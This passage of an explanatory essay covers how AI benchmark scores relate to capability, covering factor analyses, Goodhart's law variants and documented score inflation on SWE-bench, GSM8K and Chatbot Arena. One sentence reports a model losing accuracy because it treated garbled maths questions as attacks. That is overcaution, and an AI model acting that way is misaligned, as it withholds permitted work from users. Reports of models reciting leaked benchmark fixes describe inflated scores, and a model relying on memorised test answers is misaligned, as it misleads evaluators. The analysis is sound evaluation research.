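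Llama-3.1-405B answered 62 percent of the relevant questions correctly, and its ability in natural science was measured at 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its average below 40 percent but leave its ability at 4.3. Burden uses mazes to draw the same distinction between average score and ability.

The ratings also help explain conflicting reports about whether models can reason. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5 percent on GSM8K and 13.3 percent on OlymMATH Hard, two benchmarks whose designers say they test mathematical reasoning. The model's ability in quantitative reasoning was 4.5, on a scale where a typical GSM8K question is at level 2. Questions on OlymMATH Hard reach 4 or 5 on several scales.

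Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models. They measured how often the program predicted a higher chance of success on a question the model got right than on one it got wrong. Random guessing would do this half the time. The program did it 84 percent of the time on new questions from familiar tasks, 81 percent on new tasks, and 75 percent on new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did about as well on familiar tasks, but its accuracy fell more on new tasks and much more on new benchmarks.

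These results are good evidence that the ratings capture much of what makes questions hard for language models. They are weaker evidence that the 18 scales correspond to 18 real abilities, because some of the predictive power comes from features such as how unusual a question is or how easy the answer is to guess. The levels are also based on estimates of how many people could answer, and a question that almost no one can answer may be easy for a model that has memorised the relevant facts. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, which is now old, and the set has few questions at level 5 or above, so testing the latest models would require harder ones.

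The 15 profiles suggest at least two sources of improvement. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering, even small ones, did better at logical and quantitative reasoning and at understanding other minds. A single overall score would hide this difference.

The ratings also show how Thomson's explanation could apply to real benchmarks. One set of civil service exam questions was designed to test logical reasoning, but its questions varied more in how much applied and social science they required. None of the 20 benchmarks both covered its intended abilities well and kept other demands low. Benchmarks with different names may therefore require the same unintended skills, which would make their scores rise together.

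### When structure and prediction disagree

Zhu applied both kinds of check to the same scores in August 2026. Some leaderboards now include "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work such as professional assignments or command-line tasks. Zhu tested whether these measure anything that a general score does not, using data from the leaderboard of the company Artificial Analysis on 6 July 2026. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately. Of these, 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks in the study, four of which were economic. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and the thresholds for passing before analysing the scores.

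Zhu tested whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own. A common rule is to keep a factor only if it is larger than random data of the same size would produce, and only one factor met it. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5 percent of the benchmarks' shared variance.

Release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on that first factor. If children of all ages took the same tests, their reading and arithmetic scores would rise together largely because older children are better at both. Similarly, newer models tend to do better across benchmarks. After Zhu removed the effect of release date from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell to 59.6 percent. The sample is too small to estimate this change precisely, and the true change could be anything from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5. Even after this adjustment,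 only one factor met the standard, so the economic benchmarks failed the structural test.

For the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. One set of predictions used the average of the 11, and another used three factors calculated from them. On the economic benchmarks, the average explained 77.1 percent of the variation and the three factors explained 80.8 percent. The improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The factors improved predictions slightly more for the other eight benchmarks. The 12 benchmarks therefore seem to measure more than one thing, but the economic ones don't differ from the rest in this respect.

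The two results are compatible. With only 96 configurations, the structural test can detect a second factor only if it is large, while even a small one can slightly improve predictions. The predictive result is more fragile. It held for the two linear methods, which fitted the data best, but reversed for the two based on decision trees. Zhu also never hid all four economic benchmarks at once, so the other three could help predict the missing one.

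On this evidence, one dimension accounts for most of the differences between current models, and it is closely tied to how new they are. The general score is therefore probably less useful for choosing between two models released in the same month than for comparing this year's models with last year's.

### Rankings without a unit

Even if a general score puts models in the right order, it may not show how far apart they are. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure does. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but we wouldn't call them 50 percent better. To claim that progress is speeding up, or that one advance was twice the size of another, we need a scale on which every step represents the same amount of capability, as degrees Celsius do for temperature.

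The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from about 50 benchmarks, looks like such a scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

Here α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If α is 1, raising a score from 27 to 50 percent takes one unit of capability, and raising it from 50 to 88 percent takes two. These distances depend on the formula, which Epoch chose because it is standard. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores equally well and would give different distances.

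Lewis concedes that changing the curve would barely affect the overall trend. A more serious problem is that the index assumes a curve of the same basic shape for every benchmark. Designers write new benchmarks to separate the latest models, so a change in the trend could come from the benchmarks rather than the models. The index shows progress speeding up in 2024, around the time models trained to reason appeared and designers began to produce many more reasoning benchmarks. Lewis suspects the coincidence explains some of the acceleration but calls the evidence far from conclusive.

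The evaluation group METR measures models in a natural unit, time. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, this upgrade would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis points out that a model's time horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6 percent of METR's tasks that it completes. The same results therefore look steady on a graph of tasks completed and accelerating on a graph of minutes, and neither graph shows whether capability itself is growing steadily or accelerating.

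The same difficulty applies to the scales of Zhou and colleagues, who designed them so that level 6 represents twice the demand of level 3. Each step up is supposed to cut the number of people who could answer by a factor of ten. But this is a fact about people, and it doesn't imply that a model with an ability of 4 is twice as capable as one with an ability of 2.

These points are compatible with rankings and with the existence of a general ability. Physicists could tell hotter from colder long before they had a theory of temperature, and Lewis allows that a theory of intelligence might one day supply the missing unit. For now, no measurement supports claims that one model is twice as intelligent as another.

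### Findings that don't form a chain

People mostly want a general score so they can infer that a model will be good at some job, which usually means combining several studies. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that combining two well-supported findings may not produce a well-supported conclusion, and uses legal research as the main example.

Suppose one study shows that a model answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly when given the relevant documents. Another study, of a product that finds its own sources and drafts memos, shows that lawyers catch 99 percent of the made-up citations in its drafts. These results don't show that the memos will be reliable once lawyers have checked them, because the first study never measured whether the model could find cases and the second counted only invented citations. If the product misses a crucial case in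 one memo out of five, a fifth of the finished memos will be seriously wrong even though both findings are true.

According to Reynolds, legal publishers advertised research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Varun Magesh and colleagues then tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and found that each company's tools hallucinated on more than 17 percent of queries.

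The conclusion can fail even when two studies cover the same systems and the same requests, because an average catch rate can hide differences between systems. Suppose 100 draft memos by a high-scoring system contain 10 errors, and 100 by a low-scoring system contain 90. Reviewers catch 90 of the 100 errors, but only 4 of these are the better system's. The weaker system mostly invents citations, which are easy to spot, while the better one mostly leaves out cases, which is hard to notice. The better system's finished memos therefore contain 6 errors and the weaker system's contain 4. Applying the average catch rate to each system would have predicted 1 and 9.

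A law firm can avoid the problem by testing the finished memos directly. Reynolds describes a hypothetical firm that checks 200 memos on whether termination clauses are enforceable and 200 on how much notice an employer must give. After review, 1 of the first group and 18 of the second are defective. The firm could reasonably use the product for questions about enforceability but not for questions about notice, even though both are employment law. It could decide this without knowing whether the underlying model has a general ability for legal reasoning, and its results would not show that the model has one.

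Claims about general capability often depend on several linked inferences. Suppose one study finds a general factor in benchmark scores, and another finds that models with high factor scores do well at office work. Predicting that next year's top-scoring model will do well at office work requires assuming that the factor means the same thing in next year's models, which it may not. Reynolds cites Krakauer's preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, in which the largest component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64 percent after reasoning models arrived.

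Testing models in more subjects does not by itself show whether they have a general ability. Good scores in law, mathematics and coding fit the hypothesis that a model has one, but they also fit the hypothesis that it is good at short tasks in familiar formats, with all the necessary information supplied. Adding a short, familiar test in biology would not help to decide between these hypotheses, since both predict a good score. That would take a task on which they predict different scores, such as a long one for which the model has to find its own information.

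## How aiming at a test weakens it as evidence

The problems of calibration would exist even if developers ignored benchmarks while building their models. In practice, developers watch the scores closely, and a high score helps to sell a model. Goodhart's law describes what happens to a measure when people treat it as a target.

### A remark about the money supply

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly. Many instead targeted some measure of the money supply, which they could influence and which had moved with incomes and prices in the past. Charles Goodhart, who was an adviser at the Bank of England at the time, recalls in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart’s law* (2018) that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures central banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year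 he proposed a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a humorous throwaway line and based it on limited observation rather than a theory.

The British case shows how such a collapse can happen. Until 1971 the Bank of England limited how much banks could lend, and the main banks ran a cartel that fixed their interest rates. Economists used data from this period to estimate how the amount of money depended on incomes and interest rates. *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (Hacche, 1974) reports that one economist concluded the equations were accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy".

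The Bank then ended both the limits and the cartel. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, describes how banks competed by paying more on deposits and charging less on loans, until at times a company could make a profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. M3, a broad measure of money that includes such deposits, grew at an annual rate of almost 30 percent over six months of 1973, far faster than the equations implied. One of the Bank's tools for restraining lending made this worse by further narrowing the gap between loan and deposit rates. That gap had never changed under the cartel, so nobody could have estimated its effect from past data. Goodhart thinks much of the extra money was artificial and meant little for the real economy. M1, a narrower measure, stayed close to what its equation predicted.

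The old relationship between M3 and the economy was systematic, but it depended on how banks behaved under the old rules. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, gives a simpler example in which sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would probably fail, since people can marry without a ring and have children without marrying.

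Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the social scientist Donald Campbell with noticing the problem before Goodhart. In 1996 Keith Hoskin, writing about accountability, extended Goodhart's law to every measure that becomes a target. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern cited him in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, and gave the law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was that the more people expect students to get an upper second-class mark in exams, the less that mark distinguishes one student from another.

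Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, thinks the popular version of Goodhart's law is too broad. A thermostat makes room temperature a target, and temperature remains a good measure of how warm the room is. Anyone trying to eliminate smallpox can safely aim at the number of smallpox infections. Davies reads Goodhart as talking about proxies for something nobody can observe directly, the internal state of a complex system. Reasoning and intelligence fit that description. A firm that only wants its tax forms filled in correctly has much less to fear from Goodhart's law, because it can test models on tax forms and choose the best one.

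### Four ways for score and ability to separate

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which aiming at a measure weakens it as evidence. Its examples are mostly about schools, wind and cobras, but each mechanism has an equivalent in AI benchmarks.

**Regressional** Goodhart arises because anyone who selects for a high score also selects for the chance errors that raised it. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions of a model, each with a 70 percent chance of answering any question on a 100-question benchmark correctly. The best score among them will typically be about 78. If the developer publishes that score, it will overstate the model's ability by about eight points, even though the model never saw the questions in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the wider problem "adaptive overfitting",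 in which repeated testing and tuning let information about a benchmark leak into developers' decisions.

**Extremal** Goodhart happens when selection pushes scores beyond the range in which anyone has checked what they mean. Suppose that 4 percent of a benchmark's official answers are wrong. Among models that score between 30 and 80 percent, a higher score is a sign of greater knowledge. But a model that always gave the true answer would score 96 percent, so a higher score than that suggests the model has picked up mistakes in the answer key.

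Essay-grading software has a similar weakness. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) reports that at least 22 US states used programs that focus on features such as sentence length and vocabulary. These features may be a fair guide to quality in ordinary student essays, but computer-generated gibberish with many sophisticated words also gets good marks.

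**Causal** Goodhart happens when someone raises a test score by a method that doesn't improve the ability being tested. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two school tests whose results are correlated. If a teacher trains students in general test technique, their scores may rise on both tests, but the correlation between them is likely to fall. A developer can do the same to a language model by giving it practice at multiple-choice questions, so that it learns to spot which option the examiner has worded most carefully. Its chemistry score will improve even though it has learned no chemistry. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that human testers have long worried about such coaching.

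**Adversarial** Goodhart involves someone whose goals differ from those of the person relying on the measure. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. With benchmarks, the reader wants to know how good a model is, while the company wants customers. A company that runs 30 benchmarks and publishes the ten best results reports no false numbers, but a reader who takes the ten as a fair sample will overestimate the model.

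Several of these problems may affect a single score at once, and they need different remedies. In the example of the 20 versions, adding more questions would shrink the margin due to luck. It would not remove the advantage a model gets from guessing what the examiner wants, because that skill would help it on the new questions too.

### How much of an outstanding score is luck

The simplest model of regressional Goodhart treats a score as the sum of two parts:

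$$M = G + \xi$$

M is the measure, G is the goal (here, the ability) and ξ is an error that is independent of the goal. Suppose that ability and error both follow normal distributions, or bell curves, with a mean of zero, so that a score of zero is average. The expected ability of a system with score m is then

$$E[G \mid M = m] = m \cdot \frac{\mathrm{var}(G)}{\mathrm{var}(G) + \mathrm{var}(\xi)}$$

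If ability and error have equal variances, ability accounts, on average, for half of a model's lead over the average score, because neither is a likelier source of a high score than the other. A model that scores 30 points above average is then, on average, only 15 points better in ability, and error accounts for the rest. If the error's standard deviation is half as large as the ability's, ability's expected share of the lead rises to 0.8, or 24 points.

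"Luck" here means everything that affects the score apart from the ability being tested, including a question format that happens to suit one model. Repeating the test averages out some kinds of luck, but it doesn't remove the advantage from a suitable format.

Under this model, a higher score still indicates higher expected ability. A system that scores 40, for example, has an expected ability of 20. The loss of evidence mostly affects comparisons near the top. With equal variances, the correlation between score and ability is 0.71 across all systems, but only about 0.30 among the top 1 percent of scorers. A benchmark can therefore be good at separating strong systems from weak ones but poor at ranking the leaders, which many people use it to do.

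Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental Goodhart effect and say it is unavoidable, because no measure is exact. It is mild, however, because the relation between score and ability is the same after selection as before, and anyone who knows the two variances can correct for the error by shrinking the score toward the mean. Goodhart's complaint about the money supply, by contrast, was that the relation itself had changed.

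### When the very highest scores mislead

The result depends heavily on assuming that errors follow a bell curve, where enormous errors almost never happen. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are still rare but much more common. Many people are more than ten times as rich as the average person, but nobody is ten times as tall, so wealth has a heavy tail and adult height has a thin one.

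El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out what happens as someone selects ever higher scores under different assumptions about the tails. These are their main cases when error is independent of the goal:

| Goal | Error | Expected goal as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
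| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | Power law (heavy tail) | Rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal's | Keeps rising |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it does harm. The third row shows the harm. Ability can add at most 1 to the score, so a score of 50 must be nearly all error. In the example they plot, the probability of an error of size x is proportional to 1/x^3.5, so an error of 49 is only about 7 percent more likely than an error of 50. A system with an ability of 1 needs an error of 49 to score 50, and a system with an ability of 0 needs an error of 50, so the score gives almost no reason to favour the more capable system. The expected ability is back near 0.5, the same as for a system picked at random.

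At less extreme thresholds, scores and ability can even have a negative correlation. If the threshold is m, a system with ability g needs an error of at least m − g to get over it. The average score of the systems that succeed is

$$m + \frac{m - g}{\beta - 2}$$

where β is the exponent, 3.5 in this example. With a threshold of 2, successful systems with no ability average 3.33, while those with the maximum ability average 2.67. The less capable ones needed a bigger error to reach the threshold, and under a power law, systems that need a bigger error also tend to overshoot by more.

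This can happen even if the measure looks excellent overall. As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it may be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction of candidates than √(ρ⁻² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal. By this guide, the smallest safe selection is about the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 percent at 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

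El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a simulation that did not assume a power law. They used a test to choose among 100,000 versions of a simple algorithm that recommended content to a user. The test underestimated how much past recommendations would shape the user's tastes. Test results and true results had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the best test result had a true result of 986, when the best available was 56,539. This is one toy example, and they don't regard it as compelling evidence about practice, but it shows that the version with the best test result can be far from the best available even when test results and true results are strongly correlated.

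Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter, even though the correlation among top scorers fades towards zero. They call this case benign. They also construct a heavy-tailed example in which systems with the lowest values of the goal tend to get the largest errors. In this example, stricter selection makes the expected goal fall below the average and approach zero, its minimum. It falls faster when the tail is thinner. Doubling an already high threshold divides the expected goal by about four with a tail parameter of 3, and by about eight with a parameter of 4.

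A percentage score can't exceed 100, so the errors on most benchmarks have a limit and the theorems don't apply literally, but a few very large errors are enough to produce the same pattern. Imagine 1,000 models whose true abilities are spread evenly between 40 and 90 percent. Of these, 990 score within two points of their ability. The other ten, chosen at random, trained on the answers and score 100. The correlation between score and ability is about 0.96. But every model that scores above 92 is one of the ten, and their average ability is about 65, while models that score between 85 and 90 have an average ability of about 87. The weakest of the ten have the largest errors, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, because a model with an ability of 40 gains 60 points from the leaked answers and one with an ability of 90 gains only ten.

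Whether real benchmarks have errors like this is an empirical question, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice. The mathematics shows that validating a benchmark across all models does not validate its top scores, but it can't show that the top scores on any actual benchmark are wrong.

### What targeting does to a pass

Restating Goodhart's law in terms of likelihood ratios helps in judging a machine's ability. In the earlier example, 90 percent of capable systems and 10 percent of incapable ones passed a test, so a pass raised the probability that a system was capable from 0.2 to 0.69.

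Now suppose developers aim at the test and find tricks that let 60 percent of incapable systems pass. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and

$$P(\text{capable} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.18}{0.66} \approx 0.27$$

Out of 100 systems, 18 capable ones still pass, but 48 incapable ones now pass too. A pass has therefore lost most of its value as evidence of capability, even though the questions and the pass mark have not changed.

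The table adds two variations, both with invented numbers, to show other effects targeting can have. In one, developers also eliminate most of the careless failures among capable systems. In the other, training for the test gives some systems the real ability, raising the share of systems that have it from a fifth to half.

| Situation | Share of systems that are capable | Capable systems that pass | Incapable systems that pass | Probability of ability after a pass | Probability of ability after a failure |
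|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No targeting | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Tricks only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Tricks and fewer careless failures | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.006 |
| Tricks and some real learning | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

### How far the argument goes

Training towards a test can improve the systems while making the test weaker evidence of capability. Pupils who work through past mathematics papers learn some mathematics, and a model may also learn some of what it is tested on. In the last row of the table, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, the same as when developers find only tricks, yet most of the systems that pass are capable. So a system that passes may be capable even if its developers trained for the test.

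Aiming at a test can also make systems worse at other things. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model in which resources are limited and the proxy leaves out some of what people value. Maximising the proxy then reduces everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level, but this doesn't always reduce total value. In one example, value is the sum of happiness and beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. Someone who starts with 3 units of each and maximises the proxy ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. Someone who starts with 2 units of each ends up with the same amounts, but their total rises from 4 to about 4.25. A developer with a fixed budget who trains only for a coding benchmark might likewise ruin a model's writing, but if the model was poor at everything to begin with, the exchange might be worthwhile.

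A test weakened by optimisation can still provide some evidence. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that once a benchmark becomes the object of optimisation, the score increasingly measures the optimisation itself, and that a high score on a fixed benchmark cannot show that a model will cope when conditions change. No fixed test can guarantee that, but a student's exam results are evidence of how the student will do in a first job without guaranteeing it. A pass with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 is weak evidence, but passes on six independent tests of that quality would be stronger evidence than one pass on the original test, since their combined ratio is 1.5^6, or about 11. If one trick, such as skill at multiple-choice questions, gets a system through all six, the tests are not independent and the last five passes add very little.

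Failure can become stronger evidence of inability as a test becomes easier to pass, but this depends on which systems benefit. If developers find only tricks that help incapable systems pass, failure becomes slightly weaker evidence, and the probability that a failing system is capable rises from 0.03 to 0.06. If their efforts also make capable systems almost never fail, that probability falls to 0.006. For example, once every developer has trained models to follow a benchmark's answer format, a capable model will rarely lose marks by misreading the instructions, so a model that still fails probably lacks the ability. The Turing test is an exception because a machine can fail it by being too capable.

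### When "Goodhart" is an objection to a score

The law is a tendency, and even in Goodhart's own case M1 stayed close to its equation. To use the law against a particular score, a critic therefore needs to establish four things about it:

1. **The score is a proxy.** The person citing it must be drawing a conclusion about something other than the tested task.
2. **Pressure reached this score.** Developers must have had some way to raise it, such as training on similar questions, choosing among many versions, or deciding which results to publish.
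3. **The pressure helped the wrong systems.** It must have made passing relatively more likely for systems that lack the ability, so that the likelihood ratio fell. Training that only gave systems the ability would not count.
4. **The effect was large enough to matter.** If incapable systems now pass 12 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, the probability after a pass falls only from 0.69 to 0.65.

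A rising score can't establish the third point, because both real learning and clever tricks would raise it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes a similar problem with public benchmarks, where it is often unclear whether models have converged in ability or developers have all aimed at the same target. Telling these explanations apart requires results that would differ depending on which explanation is true, such as scores on new questions or on different tasks that require the same ability.

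The objection may also work against one conclusion but not another. Claude Opus 5.5 got its perfect score on a new Korean exam paper, so a critic needs a specific reason to deny that it could do as well on next year's paper. But a developer could prepare a model thoroughly for school exams without giving it many other abilities, so the objection is much stronger against the claim that the score shows general intelligence.

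Critics often can't examine a company's training data, and a company that cites its own score has little reason to look for problems. A reader who doesn't know how much the developer targeted the test can average over the possibilities. If the reader thinks incapable systems are equally likely to pass 10 percent or 60 percent of the time, the average is 35 percent. A pass then raises the probability of ability from 0.2 to 0.39. A developer who wants readers to treat the pass as stronger evidence has to give them reason to believe that incapable systems pass less often.

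## How benchmark scores have been inflated in practice

Developers can raise a model's score in several ways that add little or nothing to its ability, and since 2024 researchers have tried to measure their effect. One of the best-documented cases is SWE-bench, a test of software repair that became a standard measure of how well models program.

### SWE-bench and its leaked answers

SWE-bench came out in 2023. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works:

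1. The designers take a problem that programmers have already fixed in one of 12 public Python projects.
2. The model gets the description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, and writes its own fix.
3. The designers run tests that the model has not seen. Some of them fail on the old code and pass if the fix works, and the others check that nothing else has broken.
4. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

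Some of the original SWE-bench tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Progress on this version eventually slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the slowdown.

OpenAI's engineers audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems, or 59.4 percent. Those 82 make up about 16 percent of the full benchmark, but OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. The most common fault was a test that required details the description never mentioned. For example, one problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Other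 tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three because the original programmers had fixed them all at once.

Faults like these should make scores too low. But the projects are public, so a model's training data may include the original fixes, which would give it an advantage on exactly these problems. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1. A good programmer who had never seen the fix would probably have failed, so a pass on this problem is better evidence of memory than of skill.

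OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, for up to 15 turns each, while another model judged how much they revealed. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini reproduced a fix when given only the problem's identifier. OpenAI published examples but no count of the affected problems, so it is unclear how much the leak raised scores. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks. It had found less contamination on that test, and no model could recite a complete fix.

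On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249. Many of the faults were familiar, but some tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks.

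By the engineers' count, about 25 percent of the tasks have other faults, most of which should make a correct solution fail. A model that failed all of these tasks could score at most about 75 percent, but the best model scored 80.3 percent. It must have met some requirements missing from its instructions, perhaps by guessing them correctly from the surrounding code or by having seen the original. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

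### Rewritten arithmetic tests

A model that can recite an answer might also have been able to work it out, so recitation alone doesn't show how much memorisation raises scores. Researchers can estimate this by writing new questions of the same difficulty and measuring how far scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

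A fall in scores would be weak evidence of inflation if the new problems were harder, so the researchers compared the two sets in several ways. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22 percent of the time, and guessing would give 20 percent. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models too old to have trained on GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

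The worst-affected models lost about 8 points on the new problems. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families also scored lower, whatever their size. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K tended to lose more, with a correlation of 0.6, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The best models of the time lost almost nothing. Even the models that lost most could do a good deal of arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, dropped 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems, so its original score was inflated but mostly reflected real ability.

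Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, drew a harsher conclusion from a similar experiment. They suggested that language models don't really reason and instead try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, though GPT-4o's score hardly changed. The largest drops, of up to 65 percent, came when they added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185.

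Later work has weakened both parts of this result. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with changed names and numbers on 20 of the original models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in about half of the remaining cases. They did not test the irrelevant remarks or any of OpenAI's models.

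*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports a March 2026 rerun of the test that added supposedly irrelevant remarks to maths questions, using GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the original questions, so a language model wrote new ones. At first accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024. But many of the remarks could reasonably have affected the answer, such as a mention of last month's price. Similarly, saying that five kiwis were small may well imply that they shouldn't be counted. After a second model removed the ambiguous cases, 117 of 945 questions were left, and the drop shrank to between 0 and 2 percentage points, which could be chance. The filter may also have removed the most tempting distractions, and 117 questions are too few to rule out a small effect. Even so, the drop of up to 65 percent reported in 2024 is no longer good evidence about leading models.

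Current models still have weaknesses on altered questions, but memorised answers are not always the reason. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, rewrote the same 100 problems in seven ways and tested four models, none among the latest. The stronger ones did well despite paraphrases, typing errors and unusual layouts. All four did badly when the question came with conflicting instructions, and they tended to calculate an answer even when the premise was impossible. Answering an impossible question does look like habit, but a model that follows a conflicting instruction may still have understood the arithmetic.

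*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar split on competition mathematics problems with distorted text. Models with published weights did much worse, while leading commercial models mostly kept their accuracy. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose accuracy fell by 52 percent on average, apparently because it treated garbled questions as attempted attacks.

### Publishing the best of many scores

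Companies can also gain by choosing which scores to publish. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, in which each model i has a strength π and

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Choosing the best of 27 scores risks regressional Goodhart, because the highest score is probably due in part to luck.

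The two sides disagree about how large the effect is. Singh and colleagues simulated it but reported inconsistent gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation rests on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual scale for such scores, a 100-point lead means winning 64 percent of votes, and an 11-point lead less than 52 percent.

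Singh and colleagues also ran a real test by submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the difference is noise because the margins of error overlap, but a company that publishes its best score takes advantage of that noise. LMArena's better reply is that people keep voting after a model's release, so any lucky lead soon disappears.

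The advantage of choosing the version that Arena's visitors like best will remain after new votes come in. Two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. LMArena considers it good if the site helps companies find their best model. Whether the site does so depends on how closely its visitors' tastes match those of other users.

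Training on Arena data can also raise scores. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of it and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena requests with answers judged by a language model. As the share of Arena data in training rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, while its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, fell from 66.5 to 65.9. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is not the Arena and involves no human votes. Even so, the training doubled the model's win rate on one test without improving its score on a broader one.

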